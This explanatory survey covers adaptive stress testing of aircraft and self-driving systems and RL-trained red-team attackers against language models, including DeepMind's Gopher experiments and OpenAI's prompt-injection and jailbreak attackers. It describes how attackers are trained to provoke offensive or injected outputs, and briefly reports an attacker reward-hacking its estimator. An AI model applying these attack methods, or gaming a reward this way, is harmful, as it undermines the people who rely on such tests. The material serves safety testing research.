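Tests of vehicles need a different threat model from tests of Go programs. An attacker in Go may play any legal move, because a human opponent could play the same one, but pedestrians, pilots and gusts of wind aren't trying to make a machine fail. If a simulator allows any behaviour, a crash is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers want to know which crashes are likely enough to matter, so adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, rewards the attacker for reaching a failure by a probable path.

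Its first target was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. Both track nearby aircraft and tell pilots to climb, descend or hold level when a collision may be 20 to 40 seconds away.

### The reward for a probable failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a problem in which an agent makes a series of choices. The state s is the whole situation in the simulator, including the target's own internal state. The attacker's action x is a disturbance, meaning anything the simulator would otherwise draw at random, such as a gust or a pilot's decision to turn. The simulator then moves forward one step, with the target responding as it normally would. A separate model, built from data or expert judgement,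 gives the probability p(x | s) of each disturbance in ordinary operation. The reward is

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning because it maximises sums of rewards. Among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable. The distance term helps at the start, when almost no run fails, by showing the attacker which runs came close to failure. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest approach.

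For example, suppose two aircraft can come dangerously close in two ways. In the first, three mildly unusual things happen, each with probability 0.1: one pilot turns early, the other begins to climb, and the first then levels off late. In the second, one aircraft makes a single violent dive, which has probability 0.00001. If everything else on both paths is nearly certain, the first path has a probability of 0.001 and a log-probability of −6.9, while the second has a log-probability of −11.5. Both earn the same bonus, so the first scores 4.6 higher, which means it is 100 times as probable. A search for the failure with the fewest disturbances would choose the dive instead.

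The bonus, R_E, has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for unusual events. If R_E were zero and d were in miles, a flight in which the aircraft missed each other by two miles would score about −2. That is better than either failure would score, so the attacker would learn to avoid causing failures. With a bonus of 100, the two failures score 93.1 and 88.5. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), a later description of the method, avoids the problem in its aircraft example by making the penalty for not reaching a failure infinite.

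The search compares the probabilities of single paths and doesn't add them up for each kind of failure, so the most likely path may not belong to the most common kind. If there were 1,000 different dives, each with probability 0.00001, the probability of a dive of some kind would be about 0.01, ten times that of the first path.

The objective also doesn't reward the attacker for variety. Its log-probability term plays the same role as the cross-entropy part of a language-model attacker's KL penalty, with the disturbance model as the reference policy. But the objective lacks the entropy part, which PISmith keeps, so the best attacker puts all its probability on one path. *ASTPrompter* (2024) later applied the search for likely failures to language models.

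### Near-collisions in ACAS X

The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues worked around this by having the attacker choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the attacker can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it, without any other information about the target.

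To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible flights and repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the root, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + c·√(log N / n). Q is the average reward from that branch so far, N counts visits to the current point, n counts how often the search has tried the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. New seeds join the tree gradually.
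2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the flight with random seeds.
3. Use the total reward to update the averages along the path, and keep a record of the best flight.

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a model of US radar data, and 100 encounters between three aircraft converging on a point. The simulated pilots obeyed every vertical instruction exactly, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. The attacker controlled the rest of their flying.

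The tree search found near-collisions in 18 of the two-aircraft encounters and 25 of the three-aircraft ones. The encounters began in situations likely to cause conflict, and the attacker then made them worse, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison on the two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time on a laptop found no near-collisions. A near-collision might still be possible in encounters where the tree search found none.

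Several failures came from timing. ACAS X would tell the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before the pilot responded, so the pilot started climbing from below. The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages, were told to follow the same climb rate, and kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

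Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators with the same seeds, rewarding the attacker when one system failed and the other didn't. The attacker searched from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which avoids many needless alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The counts agree with the general finding that ACAS X is safer, but they don't measure how much safer. That finding comes from ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the risk of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

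### Pedestrians who walk into cars

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The attacker controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. They tried both tree search and deep reinforcement learning, in which a policy-gradient method trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. If a run ended without a collision, the attacker lost 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

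The neural network found likelier collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1% as many calls to the simulator, but their figures support this in only two scenarios. In the third, it needed 43% as many. The tree search counts are also totals over 100 runs. Compared with a single run of tree search, the network needed about one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many calls in two scenarios, but far more in the third. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) then introduced a version that needs no access to the simulator's internal state and covers many starting positions with a single attacker.

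Only one of the three crosswalk scenarios exposed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found the same problem in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures that the search returned, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped.

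Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. One counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke a set of formal driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for more than a chosen share of the run. With this reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision found, and usually for more than a quarter of the time. The other rewards the attacker for paths unlike those it has already found. Of 25 failures found this way, four were the car's fault, six involved one car getting too close to the other, and 15 still came from pedestrians.

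Rules for assigning blame need care, because a car that is not at fault may still have been able to avoid the crash. For example, a car that stays in another driver's blind spot may break no rule, but a cautious driver would have moved. The result also depends on the numbers in the rules, such as the car's reaction time. Corso and colleagues assumed that the car could react instantly, which suited their simulator, but real vehicles take time to react.

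### An adversarial car in front

Another way to keep crashes relevant is to restrict what the attacker can do. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) trained an attacker to drive the lead car on a straight highway. They tested two neural networks, each of which drove the car behind and tried to stay two seconds back. One had learned by imitating example driving and the other by reinforcement learning. The attacker could change only its own speed, within limits on speed, braking and acceleration. Its reward increased as the following car got closer and didn't depend on how probable the attacker's behavior was.

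| Test | Imitation learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 10 hours of manually designed tests | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap in those tests | 23.8 m | 7.8 m |
| Collisions with the attacker at speeds the targets had trained on (12,500 episodes) | 2,433 | 0 |
| Collisions with the attacker over all four speed ranges (50,000 episodes) | 11,227 | 16 |

The imitation network looked safer in the manual tests because it kept a much larger gap, but it did worse than the other network against the attacker. It kept accelerating whenever the gap was above two seconds, even if the car in front was already braking. The attacker learned to open a gap, wait for the other car to speed up, and then brake hard. All 16 collisions with the other network happened when the lead car could drive at speeds higher than any in that network's training.

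Kuutti and colleagues present this as a clear advantage over manual testing, but the two tests differed greatly in length. Each episode lasted up to five minutes, and against the imitation network the attacker needed between 245 and 1,031 episodes on average to cause its first collision. That is at least about 20 hours of simulated driving, twice as long as the whole manual test. Each training run also settled on one way of causing crashes, so the researchers had to compare several runs to see the range of methods. And because the reward doesn't account for probability, the results don't show how often a real driver would behave like the attacker.

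Companies disclose little about their use of such attackers. *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, a blog post from Interconnects, recommends them to makers of robots and self-driving cars. It mentions a couple of companies that already train such attackers but didn't want the details made public.

### Recovering a crash rate

These attackers produce examples of crashes, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on public roads also needs to know how often it will crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), trained an attacker to estimate this rate faster than ordinary driving could. They put the US crash rate for human drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, so showing that a car is equally safe takes hundreds of millions of miles or more.

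Their attacker controls simulated traffic around the car. Most of the time, the other vehicles follow a model of human driving fitted to recorded data. At critical moments, a formula picks out the vehicle and manoeuvre most likely to cause trouble, and the attacker chooses only the probability of that manoeuvre. Importance weighting then corrects the crash count for the extra danger, as it did in the chatbot example. Because a drive has many steps, the weight of each crash is now a product of ratios,

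W = ∏ P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

where P is the probability of the manoeuvre u at time step k in normal traffic and q its probability under the attacker. The average of W over all tests, counting zero for those without a crash, estimates the crash rate in normal traffic.

Suppose a driver cuts in sharply with probability 0.0001, and half of these cut-ins cause a crash. The true crash rate is 0.00005 per test. If the attacker raises the probability of a cut-in to 0.1, 5% of tests end in a crash, and each crash gets a weight of 0.001. Estimating the true rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, would take about 600,000 tests in normal traffic but only about 570 with the attacker.

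In practice the reduction in tests is smaller, because the weights vary. In Feng and colleagues' basic test, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. With the attacker, it crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic, and after weighting, the crash rate agreed with the rate in normal traffic. Reaching the same precision took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. The 190 million tests would contain about 30 crashes and the 91,000 about 290, so each weighted crash gave about a tenth as much information as an ordinary one.

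Training this attacker was difficult because most moments on the road don't affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues deleted those moments from the training data and joined up the rest. They proved that this leaves the policy gradient correct on average and never makes it noisier. In a simpler task, where the attacker only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. PPO learned well from the remaining data but made no progress on the full data.

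The correction works only if the attacker sometimes produces every kind of crash that normal traffic can. The attacker's reward was highest when the estimate varied least, so it was penalised for crashes with large weights. When the attacker gathered its own training data, it could reduce the penalty by no longer causing crashes that were hard to evaluate. This reward hacking made the estimated crash rate too low. The researchers solved the problem by gathering the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

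They also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million each in normal traffic. However, they had simplified the model of human driving to keep the number of laps manageable, so these rates describe simplified traffic. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests covered its decisions but not its ability to detect other cars.

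Liu, Yan and colleagues, from the same group, extended the approach in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They estimated that the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe crashes about three times per thousand miles in simulated city traffic, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the group's simulator, explains that a fixed list of dangerous scenarios cannot yield such a crash rate because it doesn't include how often each scenario occurs.

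Liu and colleagues still use a list of 14 scenarios for a separate test of basic skills. They grade each case by comparing the braking needed to avoid a crash with recorded human braking, and leave out cases that need harder braking than any human driver managed. This cutoff removes unavoidable crashes without assigning blame, but it may also remove some that a machine with faster reactions could have avoided. Autoware.Universe failed at least six of the 14 scenarios. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happen in unremarkable conditions, so a search for strange situations should not replace tests of ordinary driving.

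### When the simulator is wrong

Both the likeliest path and the weighted crash rate depend on the model of normal behaviour, and small errors in it multiply. In the two-aircraft example, suppose each of the three mild disturbances really has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Their joint probability is then one in a million, and the violent dive becomes the likelier failure. Treating disturbances as independent can instead make the joint probability too low. If one distracted pilot causes all three, and the first makes each of the others 90% likely, the joint probability is 0.081, which is 81 times the 0.001 calculated by assuming independence. An attacker that maximises probability will also tend to find paths that the model wrongly rates as likely.

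Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer in reality than it predicted. It also modelled sensors without random noise, so the search could not find failures caused by that noise. An expert has to review each result before anyone changes the design. For instance, making ACAS X react earlier to sudden manoeuvres would also have produced more false alarms.

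The method continues to spread, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to use it to test systems at sea. Recent work on cars has concentrated on making the simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared real crashes with those from two existing generators. Real drivers usually braked before the impact, but the simulated drivers mostly kept accelerating and showed little sign of an emergency response. The paper's own system, CrashSim, looks up a similar real crash and uses it to guide a generative model of traffic. It reproduced human braking and the mix of crash types more closely than the existing generators did. Its set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes also showed clearer differences between five driving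 programs than ordinary traffic did. But the set contains only situations that have already become dangerous, so a program's failure rate on it does not measure crashes per mile.

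## DeepMind's first language-model attacker, 2022

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought the training loop described earlier to large language models. A vehicle simulator can detect collisions, and recorded traffic shows how people normally drive. Chatbots have no such simple definition of failure, and before a release there are no recorded conversations to imitate. The researchers filled both gaps with language models, using one to write the test questions and another to judge the replies.

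Earlier work had already used reinforcement learning to attack chatbots. In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find inputs that made a small, frozen dialogue model give a particular reply. The network's reward increased as the model's reply got closer to the chosen one. *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020) extended this to replies containing chosen words. Both methods required someone to specify the bad output in advance, whereas Perez and colleagues' judge could flag offensive replies that nobody had thought of.

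DeepMind built the attacker to find failures that developers had not anticipated. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its launch because users had provoked it into posting racist and sexual messages. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that attack. Developers already paid people to look for such weaknesses, but the expense limited how many they found.

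### The target, the attacker and the judge

The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher had learned only to continue text, so its developers made it act as a chatbot by starting each conversation with a hand-written introduction describing a polite, respectful and inclusive assistant. The chatbot had no RLHF to reinforce this behaviour, so it was a much easier target than later assistants. By 2026, attackers were targeting far more capable systems. *GPT-Red*, for example, describes an attack on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

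The attacker was also Gopher, with a different introduction. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that an effective attacker needs a lot of information about its target, which a model attacking a copy of itself already has. He expected later work to add other models as attackers, for variety.

Perez and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher as the judge. It estimated the probability that a message was offensive, given the conversation so far, and a probability of at least 0.5 counted as a failure. The training data came from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), for which Xu, Ju and colleagues paid crowdworkers to goad several earlier chatbots into unsafe replies in 14-turn conversations. This produced 5,784 conversations with a label on each message.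 The judge's classifications matched these labels 84.5% of the time.

### Four ways to generate questions

Perez and colleagues tried four methods, and each one after the first built on the results of an earlier one. All the questions were conversation openers, so the target replied only once to each.

In zero-shot generation, the attacker sees no examples. It receives the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and continues the list. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way, many of them small talk about work, family or hobbies. The judge flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as failures. This method needs no training and gives a rough idea of how the chatbot handles ordinary opening questions.

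Few-shot generation puts five of the zero-shot questions into the list before the attacker continues it. The probability of choosing a question is proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1. The formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty has the same exponential weights, with β in place of 0.1, but here the weights only select the examples that the attacker sees before writing new questions. The share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%, with almost no loss of variety.

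For supervised learning, Perez and colleagues trained the attacker to imitate the zero-shot questions that had succeeded. They made only one pass through the data, to preserve variety. The attacker then got offensive replies 8.7% of the time, slightly more often than with few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

Reinforcement learning adds feedback on the attacker's new questions. A supervised attacker copies old successes and never learns whether its own questions work.

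### The reinforcement learning set-up

Training began from the supervised attacker, which already succeeded more than twice as often as the zero-shot one and so had more successes to learn from. The algorithm was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method. The actor is the attacker, and the critic is a small additional network that predicts, after each word or word fragment, the final reward. This prediction serves as the baseline, which RLOO and GRPO instead calculate from a group of samples. The advantage is the actual reward minus the baseline.

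The reward for a question was

−log(1 − r)

with r again the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. If the attacker's text contained no question mark, the reward was −3 instead. The logarithm makes near-certainty very valuable. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.9, about 2.3 in each case.

To keep the attacker from settling on a single question, Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The quantity to minimise was

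α · KL + (1 − α) · (A2C loss)

Dividing by 1 − α shows that α/(1 − α) has the same role as β in the earlier objective. The researchers tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, which correspond to β values of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. These can't be compared directly with the β values in the worked example, because the reward has a different scale.

Irving told AXRP that to train the attacker, the team reused its code for learning from human preferences, replaced the reward, and needed only a little tuning. The model's size was harder to deal with. To save memory, the researchers trained only the last 16 of the attacker's 80 layers, and they still had to spread the networks over 128 machines.

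### Success and variety

Perez and colleagues compared the methods using 2,598 questions from each, the number they had from the crowdworkers. They measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which compares each question's wording with that of 1,000 others and records the closest match, so a higher score means more repetition. They also counted how many of the three-word sequences in the questions were unique.

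| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Questions themselves offensive | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
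| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At α = 0.4, reinforcement learning improved on the supervised attacker with little loss of variety. At α = 0.35, the success rate doubled, but the share of unique sequences fell by almost half. A developer who tried only one value could easily have missed how much this modest change in the penalty mattered.

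The researchers also tested a much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters, using few-shot generation that favoured successful examples even more strongly. It got offensive replies 13.4% of the time, nearly as often as the reinforcement learning attacker at α = 0.4, and its questions were far more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the α = 0.4 attacker. Only reinforcement learning produced success rates well above 14%.

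### The "invisible" questions

With α = 0.3, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". Most asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The chatbot tended to accept the premise and describe something unpleasant, such as spying on people.

The paper's random samples of eleven questions from each attacker suggest how the collapse developed. At α = 0.4, two of the eleven questions begin with "if" and one mentions invisibility. At α = 0.35, all eleven begin with "if", but only two mention invisibility. At α = 0.3, all eleven begin with "if" and eight mention invisibility. The attacker seems to have settled first on hypothetical questions, then on hypotheticals about invisibility. The samples are small, but they fit the measurements of variety.

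This weakness had appeared before reinforcement learning. When Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 zero-shot failures into 100 groups by wording, one group consisted of questions about acting without consequences, including becoming invisible. Training made the attacker exploit this weakness much more often, so the rise from 3.7% to 42.3% doesn't mean that it found eleven times as many kinds of failure. Questions containing the word "invisible" would have produced almost half of the failures even if every other question had caused one.

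An attacker rewarded only for success can lose variety, because it has no reason to switch from a question that works to one that works less often, even if the second would reveal something new. Korbak and colleagues, who included Perez, noted similar losses in translation, summarisation and code generation. The KL penalty slows the loss but does not reward finding a second weakness. Later researchers added separate rewards for new kinds of attack.

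A replication with small public models collapsed in the same way. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) used GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, to attack Facebook's BlenderBot. The most successful attacker got offensive replies to 69% of its questions, but 83% of the questions contained the same sexual word.

The results depended heavily on the starting model, and each attacker mostly built on what its starting model could already do. The attacker that succeeded 69% of the time began from a supervised model trained to imitate successful few-shot questions. That model already succeeded 42% of the time, and the few-shot questions had also used the sexual word frequently. Another attacker began from a model trained on successful zero-shot questions, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate only from 3.7% to 4.2%.

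### Comparison with human-written questions

The crowdworkers' questions got offensive replies 11.7% of the time. The attacker at α = 0.4 got them slightly more often, with questions that were similarly varied and much less offensive. About 10% of the attacker's inoffensive questions led to an offensive reply, compared with 5% of the crowdworkers'. (The paper assigns the underlying figures to α = 0.3, but they add up only for α = 0.4.) These failures matter more for ordinary users, who may get an offensive reply to a harmless question.

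However, the comparison favours the attacker because it had trained against Gopher for many rounds, while the crowdworkers had written their questions for other chatbots and never saw Gopher's replies. Xu and colleagues had also given the crowdworkers 14 turns to provoke a bad reply, but Perez and colleagues used only their opening questions. The result shows that the attacker could match an existing set of human questions, but not that it could outperform people who could adapt their questions to Gopher.

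The two sources also exposed different problems. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies to the zero-shot questions, and 37 of them never appeared in the crowdworkers' conversations. Such phrases sometimes helped the researchers trace offensive replies to their cause. For example, the chatbot repeated a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data.

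### Using other judges

The researchers also searched for other failures, without reinforcement learning, by changing the judge or the attacker's prompt. To look for leaks of training data, they used a program that flagged any reply sharing 13 consecutive words with a training document. It flagged 1,709 of the replies to the 500,000 zero-shot questions. In another test, the attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some were real numbers in the wrong context, such as a hospital's number that the chatbot gave as its own.

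The researchers also had the attacker and the chatbot hold conversations of up to eight turns each. When attackers tried to provoke the chatbot, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on, and offensive replies made later ones more likely to be offensive. Single-question tests would miss this, so the success rates in the table are weak evidence about long conversations.

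### Biased attackers and unreliable judges

Perez and colleagues warn that the attacker inherits biases from its training text, so it writes more about some topics and groups of people than others. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to cover the topics and people it neglects. They also advise developers to examine small clusters of failures, because questions that are rare in the test may be common in use. As in the earlier worked example, even the zero-shot figure of 3.7% is not the failure rate users would experience.

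The judge can also flag harmless replies as offensive. Its 84.5% accuracy was measured on the crowdworkers' conversations, in which about 40% of messages were offensive. In the zero-shot test it flagged fewer than 4% of replies, so if it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, those errors would account for more than half of the 18,444 failures. Hong and colleagues later printed an example from a different classifier, which gave a toxicity probability of 0.99 to a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends. Perez and colleagues recommend treating flagged replies as candidates for other classifiers or people to check, and later work corrects the success rate for the judge's errors.

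They consider missed failures worse, because nobody reviews a reply that the judge has passed. A developer can lower the judge's threshold to catch more failures, though this also causes more false alarms. Irving similarly told AXRP that the judge doesn't have to be very accurate as long as it misses little, since its job is to reduce a huge number of replies to a number that people can read. But if the threshold is so low that the judge flags everything, people still have to read every reply.

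The researchers found by accident that the judge was biased towards flagging messages in odd-numbered positions. This was because people had always spoken first in its training conversations and had been offensive more often than the chatbots. The judge flagged 3.5 times as many of the attacker's questions as of the chatbot's replies. When the researchers put "Hello" in front of each question to move it to second place, the number of flagged questions fell by a factor of 3.5. This corrected the scores for the questions, but the same bias may have caused the judge to flag too few of the replies, which always came second.

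## Rewarding the attacker for new kinds of attack

DeepMind's attacker received the same reward for its thousandth question about being invisible as for its first. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a chatbot can fail, but it matters to one who wants to repair it, because training the chatbot to handle one kind of attack may leave it open to others. Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of making attackers find more kinds of attack. Much of the difficulty is in measuring variety, because an attacker can often score well on the measure without finding anything new.

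### Why attackers repeat themselves

As DeepMind's results showed, an attacker rewarded only for success tends to keep using an attack that works. Hong and colleagues add that even an attacker whose output still varies can keep returning to old attacks, because the objective doesn't reward finding new ones.

Policy gradients also amplify early differences between attacks. Imagine an attacker that picks from a fixed list, with an adjustable score for each attack that determines its probability. Under the usual way of turning scores into probabilities (softmax), the gradient for the score of attack i is

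π(i) · (r(i) − r̄)

where r̄ is the attacker's current average reward. Suppose two attacks always work and the rest never do, and the attacker starts by choosing the first 10% of the time and the second 1%. Then r̄ is 0.11, and the gradient is 0.089 for the first attack and 0.0089 for the second. The first attack's score rises ten times as fast, so the first pulls further ahead even though the second works just as well. Once nearly every choice succeeds, both gradients are close to zero and the second attack stays rare. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, note that GRPO can narrow an attacker in a similar way, because it reinforces whichever prompts beat their group's average.

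Making the attacker more random helps only a little. Hong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which evens out the probabilities of the next word. In a separate test, they added a bonus for entropy. Both changes made the attacks somewhat more varied, but still much less varied than those from a method that compares each new attack with earlier ones.

### What the measures of variety miss

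Self-BLEU, which Perez and colleagues used, measures overlap in wording, so an attacker can lower it by paraphrasing. RL-Hammer, which He and colleagues cite, trains attackers to write prompt injections. When its developers rewarded varied wording and meaning, the attacker changed capital letters and added irrelevant text but kept using the same trick.

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings are meant to get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the distance is one minus the similarity. But two texts can be far apart by this measure and still ask for the same thing. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, print three prompts from one attacker that all ask, in different words, how to find out where somebody lives. Attacks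 on AI agents have a related problem, according to He and colleagues. Details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the embedding, so an old trick looks new whenever the task changes.

Yun and colleagues therefore also use a safety classifier to sort attacks into categories such as violent crime, privacy and hate. Two attacks have a distance of 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so the average distance is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. The average is low if every attack is about home addresses, but it doesn't measure how many different tricks the attacker uses. To try to identify the tricks themselves, He and colleagues instead use a language model to describe how each attack works.

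| Measure | What counts as different | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (Self-BLEU) | Different word sequences | The same trick in new words |
| Embedding distance | Different overall meaning | The same trick applied to a new topic or task |
| Categories | Different kinds of harm | How the attack works |
| Strategies | Different ways of making the target fail | Distinctions that the language model gets wrong |

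### OpenAI's two-step method

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), its researchers Beutel, Xiao and colleagues addressed this by having a language model write a varied list of goals, then using reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve them.

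Writing the goals is easy because they don't have to work as attacks. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo two examples and asked for 200 more. One example goal was to make the target persuade the user to exercise every day. Each goal comes with a grading rule, in this case whether the reply "urges daily exercise". A language model reads the target's reply and answers yes or no, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes". The researchers also used an existing collection of people's attempts to misuse a chatbot, with a language model turning each attempt into a goal and a rule.

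With a single general judge, an attacker can keep provoking insults once it has learned how. When each goal has its own rule, the attacker gets no reward for provoking an insult if the goal was to make the target insert a link.

The attacker's full reward is a product of four terms:

R = R_success × R_example × R_variety × R_length

- R_success is the judge's score.
- R_example measures how close the attack is to a simple example written for the same goal. The examples differ from one another, so staying near them keeps attacks on different goals apart.
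- R_variety measures how much the attack differs from the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal.
- R_length falls from 1 to 0.5 as the attack gets longer. Without it, the attacker could increase variety by adding arbitrary text. Beutel and colleagues also think that real people are more likely to discover short attacks.

Multiplying the terms keeps the attacker from neglecting one to do well on another. An attack that scores 1.0 for success and 0.2 for variety has the same sum as one that scores 0.6 for both, but its product is 0.2 instead of 0.36.

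### Separating style from topic

An attacker given different goals may still use the same method for each. Beutel and colleagues found attacks that made nearly the same request, for a satirical newspaper article, about different groups of people. They therefore had the attacker make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, they gave the attacker its result and asked it to try something different. R_example applied only to the first attempt and R_variety only to the later ones.

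An ordinary embedding would let the attacker earn R_variety by drifting to another topic. To prevent this, the researchers embed all the example attacks in a training batch and find the directions in which they vary, which mostly reflect topic. They then remove those directions from the embedding of each attack. If φ(p) is the embedding of attack p and P is the matrix that projects onto the topic directions, what remains is

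φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

For example, suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for topic and the second for style. Two attacks at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of −0.28, so they look very different, but they are identical once the topic number is removed. Before rescaling, R_variety is one minus the style similarity to the closest earlier attempt, so the attacker can't earn it by alternating between two styles.

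### Results for injections and jailbreaks

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers had no safety training, since otherwise they might have refused to attack.

The first test used indirect prompt injections, which reach the target in material it retrieves, such as a web page. The goals included making the target add a link or an image, use a certain phrase, or answer in a certain style. The researchers placed the injections in web pages during training and in the output of other tools for the final test, which used 1,102 new goals. No general judge can recognise whether these attacks succeed, because a reply that is right for one request may be wrong for another. The researchers therefore couldn't compare their method with earlier ones that need such a judge.

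The second test used jailbreaks, with 654 new goals from the collection of misuse attempts. Here R_success averaged the score under the goal's own rule and a score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. In the final test, an attack's success depended only on the classifier.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with ten attempts per goal, and the variety of style, where higher means more varied. Each result for a trained attacker is the average of three training runs.

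| Method | Injection success | Injection style variety | Jailbreak success | Jailbreak style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | | | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | | | 69% | 0.21 |
| Goals with their own rules, one attempt in training | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, five attempts | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
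| The same, five attempts, variety reward for style only | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

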